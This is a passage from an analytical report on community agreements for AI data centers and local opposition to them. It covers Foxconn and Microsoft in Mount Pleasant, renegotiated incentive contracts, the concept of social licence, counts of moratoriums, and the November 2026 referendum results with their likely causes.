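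The guarantees did not cover every loss. The village must make up the difference if water sales don't cover the cost of the pipes and other works built to supply Foxconn, a total of about $38 million by 2039, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Mount Pleasant Charged For Foxconn Water Shortfall*. Gallaher, a local critic, told Wisconsin Public Radio that residents were left with "a shadow of what it was that we were promised". That fairly describes the jobs, although the village did get a second company with far more money to spend.

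Microsoft has since given up payments of as much as $5 million a year that its 2023 agreement entitled it to receive from the village once its buildings reached a set value. In September 2026 the village announced that Microsoft would redirect the money, in line with its January pledge to forgo local property tax breaks. The village will get $4.9 million of each year's $5 million, and the county's economic development corporation will keep the rest, according to *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, a village release published by Urban Milwaukee. Microsoft has kept the pledge so far, and the decision could be worth a great deal if the company sticks to it, because Ehlers had budgeted $115 million for these incentives through 2039. More than 550 people work at the campus, under half of Foxconn's total.

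### Contracts rewritten out of sight

Texas officials have changed companies' job obligations with much less publicity than Wisconsin's renegotiation with Foxconn, which was public and had a result that a newly elected governor had a political reason to announce. In *Who's afraid of sunlight?*, Jensen and Thrall (2019) studied the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives companies grants for creating jobs. The researchers requested the original agreements and any later amendments, and they obtained documents for 90 of the fund's 164 grants. Some companies asked the state to block the release.

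Companies were more likely to challenge a disclosure request if they had renegotiated their award to owe fewer jobs. Jensen and Thrall conclude that these companies oppose disclosure because renegotiating privately saved them from a penalty. Another possible explanation is that companies cutting their hiring plans have more business trouble to hide from competitors. Either way, the public is less likely to see contracts with reduced job requirements. The study covers grants of all kinds rather than data centers, but the incentive to hide a reduced promise is not specific to one industry.

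Officials too may prefer an amendment, because taking money back means admitting that their deal failed, while amending the contract lets them report that the company is in compliance. A published list of clawbacks will therefore understate how often companies fall short, and a promise that looks kept may have been rewritten first. Residents can check for this by requesting any amendments along with the contract. Frederick County's agreement requires a public hearing before it can be amended.

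### Using leverage before the deal is final

In July 2026 Saline Township, Michigan, near Ann Arbor, used its leverage over a developer that still wanted a tax break. Related Digital had broken ground there a month earlier on a data center for OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). The company then raised the project's stated value to nine times the figure in its original request and asked for a $147 million tax break. According to Gardner's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026), the township approved about one-ninth of what the company wanted, which would be roughly $16 million.

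The township seems to have held the company to about the scale of its first request. It could do so because construction had already begun and the developer was unlikely to abandon the site over a local tax break. For the same reason, the township probably didn't need to grant any break. The decision prevents one kind of loss that officials would otherwise have to recover later, though it doesn't enforce an earlier promise.

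A national government also has to decide how much risk to accept, as Kenya did with Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. In May 2024 President William Ruto announced the companies' plan for a $1 billion geothermal-powered data center about 60 miles northwest of Nairobi. Two years later the project had stalled. Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when it couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, and both problems could have contributed.

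The companies in Kenya wanted the government to guarantee them a minimum income, whereas in Mount Pleasant the company gave the government such a guarantee. If Kenya had agreed and demand had been low, taxpayers would have owed money each year for computing that nobody used. Kenya refused, which avoided that risk but left it without the data center, at least for now.

The project was still stalled in September 2026, when Microsoft chose Angela Nganga, whose background is in government relations, to lead its East African business (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). The appointment suggests Microsoft still hopes to reach a deal. Unless the companies signed an unpublished agreement, the billion-dollar investment was only a pledge, and Kenya has no obvious way to enforce it.

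## What the record means for public consent to AI infrastructure

A town that can't enforce an old promise can still refuse the next project, and in 2026 hundreds of local governments paused or restricted data centers. The evidence does not show that these restrictions were mainly a response to broken promises. Residents often doubt what developers tell them, but most places acted before any company could have broken a promise to them, and many acted when no company had publicly proposed a project.

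### Social licence, from mining to AI

Social licence, or a project's acceptance by its neighbors, became a popular idea in mining. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found that the phrase appears in a 1995 American thesis on colleges and that the head of an Australian bank used it in August 1996. But people usually credit it to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold company Placer Dome. In 1996 a waste dam at one of the company's mines in the Philippines failed, and toxic mud buried a village. The next year Cooney told World Bank officials that the industry had to earn a "social license to operate".

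Two consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, turned the phrase "social license to operate" into a scale with four levels. Their paper *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate* traces the levels to a study of how acceptance of one mine changed over 15 years. They then asked representatives of the groups around that mine to rate their agreement with a set of statements on a five-point scale.

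| Level | What a company needs to reach it | In Alder Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | Nothing | Residents petition for a ban |
| Acceptance | Legitimacy: it follows the law and local ideas of fair dealing | Residents put up with the data center |
| Approval | Credibility: people believe it, usually after both sides agree what each owes | Residents support its expansion at a hearing |
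| Identification | Trust: people will take risks alongside it | Residents defend the company as their own |

In this model, promises matter most for the step from acceptance to approval. A town may tolerate a company whose promises it doubts, and may reject one that has never broken a promise, for example because officials settled the deal in secret.

Survey research on mining supports the emphasis on conduct. *The paths to social licence to operate* (Moffat and Zhang, 2014) tracked opinion in an Australian mining region over time. Three things affected people's trust in the company, and through it their acceptance of the mine: the mine's strain on local services, the quality of their contact with company staff, and whether they thought the staff treated them fairly.

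The study doesn't report jobs or payments as factors, so developers can't use it to put a dollar value on fair treatment. It also covers one region where people already lived with mining. People who dislike a mine for other reasons may rate its staff as unfair, which would make fairness look more important than it is.

### Who gets to say that a town has consented

Critics object that the term "social licence" is too vague to hold a company to anything. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* reports that researchers still disagree about what a social licence is and how to get one, which leaves many people cynical about it. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, describe it as the mining industry's response to opposition, meant to keep the industry viable rather than to develop the places where it works.

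A company that treats the absence of protest as consent would conclude that Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, consented to Meta's data center, even though its residents couldn't protest against a project they hadn't heard of.

The usual reply is that social licence "can never be self-awarded", according to *Business and Society* from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, because it depends on the consent of the people affected. Vanclay accepts that companies sometimes misuse the term but thinks it can still give communities more power. This reply works only if somebody other than the company measures consent, for example through a referendum or an independent survey rather than a count of supporters at a company open house.

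Even real consent doesn't settle whether a project is good. *The Normativity of Social Licence* makes this argument about social licence in general. A town can welcome a data center whose gas turbines pollute the air in the next town, or reject one that would have cut its property taxes with few drawbacks. A vote against a project is therefore weak evidence that its terms were bad.

The best-known use of the idea in AI came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating AI output that doesn't improve people's lives, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point'* lists health, education and productivity among the areas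 he meant.

AI could meet Nadella's condition of being useful even if companies broke their promises to host towns, because useful AI helps people everywhere while only the neighbors live with the noise. Similarly, polls have for decades found wide support for wind power in general but much less for a particular wind farm among the people who would live beside it. Microsoft seems to treat usefulness and local consent as separate problems, since it published its commitments to host communities in the same month that Nadella stated his condition.

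### Counting the refusals

The most complete count of local restrictions comes from Jason Miklian of the University of Oslo. His *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) combines four public sources into a list of 2,191 data center projects and matches it to 603 moratoriums and other restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. Of these restrictions, 534 date from 2026, 58 from 2025 and 11 from earlier years.

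The restrictions are in 445 of the country's 3,222 counties and county equivalents. A county counts if any government within it acted, so one township's restriction is enough to include the whole county. The count is uneven over time because the systematic search ran only from May to July 2026. The compilers flagged 234 of the 603 records for further checking.

Most of these counties had no project on Miklian's list:

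| Projects on record when the county's first restriction passed | Counties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, then or later | 256 | 57.5% |
| At least one already announced | 147 | 33.0% |
| At least one, with unclear dates | 33 | 7.4% |
| None then, but at least one later | 9 | 2.0% |

Counties with a recorded project were still much more likely to adopt a restriction. About 27% did, compared with 10% of counties without a recorded project.

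Counties that adopted restrictions after a project was announced usually did so quickly. Miklian counted 33 first restrictions in the six months starting with the month of a county's first announcement, nine in the next six months, and twelve in the year after that. In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction. The monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher in the first six months, or roughly one extra county in ten over the half-year, and less than half a point higher after that.

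Local news may help residents act in time, though the evidence is mixed. By the month a project entered the records, journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and in 40% of those with fewer. But 11 of the 82 counties with this early coverage later adopted restrictions, as did 10 of the 82 without it.

### Whether restrictions stopped construction

Miklian concludes that communities are more likely to stop a data center if they act within six months. His data show that communities tend to act early, but don't establish that acting early works. The comparison covers 898 projects with a known announcement month, 110 of them in counties that adopted a restriction within six months.

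| Projects | Number | Started building by October 2026 | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction in the county | 788 | 370 (47%) | Comparison group |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.89 points lower |
| Early restriction, earlier protest on record | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.35 points lower |
| Early restriction, no earlier protest on record | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.16 points lower |

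Most of the raw 31-point gap comes from differences in the projects' ages. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to start building. The gap shrinks to 7.89 points when Miklian compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for size. The 95% interval runs from 16.75 points lower to 1.99 points higher, so the data are compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

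The order of events weakens the case further. Developers canceled 24 projects in the restricted group, but ten of those cancellations are dated before the restriction. A city's rule also does not apply elsewhere in its county, and some rules exempt the project that prompted them. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but let the cloud company Nebius continue with its data center, and Miklian's method still counts that project as restricted.

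Miklian had expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized beforehand, but 17 of 71 projects went ahead in those counties, compared with only one of 39 elsewhere. His explanation is that a permit application gives residents something definite to organize against, but by then a pause that covers only new applications can't stop the project. Another possibility is that projects far enough along to get built are the ones that attract protest and press coverage.

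Opposition can also delay a project without any formal restriction. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition, estimates that such opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. *Big Tech's charm offensive to get data centres built* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That is about seven times as much per month, though projects have also grown larger. Neither total separates cancellations from short delays, so they are a better measure of friction than of projects lost.

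### The votes of November 3, 2026

Miklian found 42 questions specifically about data centers on local ballots on November 3, 2026, and the side favoring restrictions won all 42. Its share of the vote ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%.

| What the question asked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ban, pause or conditions for developers | 26 | All passed |
| Binding permission for a site or a deal | 6 | All failed |
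| Advisory support for restrictions | 3 | All passed |
| Advisory support for development | 7 | All failed |

Other counts include one exception. Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections, put the total at 40 of 41, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Fortune counted 45 measures, also with one exception, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Its measure covered large industrial projects in general, which may be why Miklian left it out.

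Harwood's voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital is already building there, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result was not a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Supporters blamed the defeat on the campaign against the measure (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*).

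Support for restrictions crossed party lines. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, 79.7% voted for the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did.

These places are not a random sample of American towns, however. Of the 41 measures Ballotpedia lists, 21 were in Ohio. Residents also tend to petition for a ban where opposition is already strong, so the margins probably overstate opposition nationally. This selection effect less easily explains why voters rejected all seven advisory questions that invited them to support development.

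National polls are less lopsided. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 39% of Americans said data centers harm the environment and 4% said they help it. The split was 38% to 6% on home energy costs and 30% to 6% on the quality of life nearby. On each question more than half gave neither answer, so many people had not made up their minds or saw no clear effect. A 2025 survey by Airedale found that 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. Airedale makes cooling equipment for data centers, so it has an interest in that result, and opinion may also have shifted between the two surveys.

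### Do broken promises explain the refusal?

There is good evidence that people distrust how developers make promises. Koyama and colleagues used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers, then grouped the arguments against them by topic. Of those arguments, 42.8% concerned water, electricity and other resources, 34.2% concerned disputed siting and secrecy, and 8% concerned political and corporate accountability. Reddit users may not live near a data center, and the researchers counted any post that raised concerns about resources as opposition, which probably inflated the share for resources.

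Local cases fit this pattern. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents learned that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. They pressed for a pause, and the council adopted one. In Birmingham, Alabama, residents and environmental advocates complained that large projects offered little in return for heavy demands on utilities, and in March 2026 the council unanimously paused new applications for 180 days. Interview research cited by Koyama and colleagues found that residents often accept that data centers are necessary but doubt that they bring many jobs. Anita Verma-Lallian, who develops data centers in Arizona, told the Associated Press that hiding a company's name "raises people's suspicion as to what's truly happening" (Huamani).

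None of this shows that people were reacting to a promise that had come due and been broken. In Waterloo, residents were angry about the city's promise to the developer. People can also doubt a jobs forecast without having counted the jobs and found too few, and residents in most states can't check the number of jobs.

Two of Miklian's findings suggest that broken promises were not the main cause of the restrictions. First, 256 of the 445 counties had no recorded project, so nobody there could have broken a promise about one. Second, where a project did prompt a restriction, the restriction usually came within six months of the announcement, years before permanent jobs and most tax revenue would arrive.

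Neither finding rules out a weaker version of the claim, that towns judge developers by what happened elsewhere. Foxconn's failure in Mount Pleasant was national news, and a council in another state could reasonably have learned from it. The list of projects also omits those that developers were still negotiating in secret, so some of the 256 counties may have had a project that officials knew about.

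Many objections have nothing to do with a company's record. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use, local control and the speed of AI's expansion. These are journalists' readings of the results, and the vote counts don't show why people voted as they did. Stan reports that data centers have become a symbol of wider worries about AI, including job losses. Keeping every promise about noise and water may do nothing to reassure someone who fears losing a job to AI.

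Local officials have noticed the change. Several people told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints used to be about noise, air pollution or how close a site was to homes, but had broadened over the previous six to twelve months into opposition to data centers in general. One local government interviewee called the national movement "largely misinformed or uninformed". That is the view of someone who receives the complaints, but one would expect general opposition if its cause lay outside any particular deal.

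The explanations also overlap. A resident who expects higher bills after a company has promised that bills won't rise is both objecting to bills and disbelieving a promise. The most defensible reading is that secrecy and doubt made opposition easier to organize, while the opposition was mostly about bills, water, noise and AI. Promising too little may matter as much as breaking promises. Miklian argues that a company's threat to build elsewhere does little to sway residents who don't expect to get its jobs. Believing all the company's numbers would give those residents no more reason to welcome the project.

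### Evidence that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, which researchers could look for:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promises nearby | Restrictions rise after a shortfall becomes public | Dated counts of jobs, tax and water use at each site |
| General mistrust of promises | Support rises when the same promise carries a penalty | A survey that shows random groups different terms |
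| Electricity bills | Opposition changes at the boundary between two utilities | Votes by precinct, matched to utility territory |
| Noise and water | Opposition is strongest close to sites and on small water systems | Votes by precinct, matched to distance and water supplier |
| AI itself | Opposition follows views of AI, wherever people live | Surveys that ask about both |

The survey would be the easiest to run. Researchers could describe the same invented project to everyone but randomly vary the number of jobs, whether the promise is a pledge or a contract with a fine, and whether the company kept its word in its last town. Differences in support larger than chance would then come from those details. But the survey would measure what people tell a pollster, which may differ from how they vote after a long local fight.

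The site counts would be the hardest to get, because several states keep them confidential. Miklian suggests LocalView, a database of public meetings, as a partial substitute. Researchers could use it to check how often speakers cite a broken promise and who made it.

### Have better terms changed any vote?

None of the November results shows a larger offer winning over a majority. The closest thing to a vote on terms was in Ashville, Ohio, where voters refused to uphold a summary of terms the village had adopted to guide its negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX. Because the question was yes-or-no, the result doesn't show whether they disliked the terms or the data center itself.

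Residents have also responded poorly to direct offers of money. Many in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, rejected a developer's offer of $10,000 per household. Sam Burleigh, a co-founder of a citizens' group in Montour County, also in Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the big technology companies' new commitments were just "propaganda". Stan describes the results of the companies' town halls and sponsorships as mixed.

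Voters have been much more willing to support binding terms when residents or officials proposed them. Perry, Ohio, passed a measure that requires hyperscale developers to give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax incentives. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval and enforceable community impact standards for projects that reach 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters backed a rule that the city must ask them before it offers a data center developer a tax incentive. These measures stop short of a ban, so their supporters may include both people who would accept a data center on the right conditions and people who wanted a ban but took the strictest option on the ballot. In Monterey Park, California, a ban won 86% of the vote in June.

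Elected officials respond more readily than voters to the terms companies offer. Effingham County's commissioners approved OpenAI's preliminary site plan after the company agreed to extra noise screening, although they had limited ability to refuse because the county allows data centers by right. Lancaster's council approved its agreement under similar constraints. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs left before Waterfront Toronto could vote on its revised plan for Quayside.

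Officials and voters may differ because a project affects them differently. A council sees the tax revenue in its budget and has to answer for the shortfall if it rejects a project, while a resident sees a small change in the tax bill and a large building. A referendum in Frederick County, Maryland, could have shown whether the very large benefits package offered there would bring voters into agreement with officials, but none was held.

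Clarksville, Arkansas, may be a better test. Bonatesta lists two referendums there in December 2026 on bonds for data center projects. If either passes, it will be the first local vote in Ballotpedia's 2026 count to favor a particular data center, and someone could then ask voters whether the terms persuaded them.
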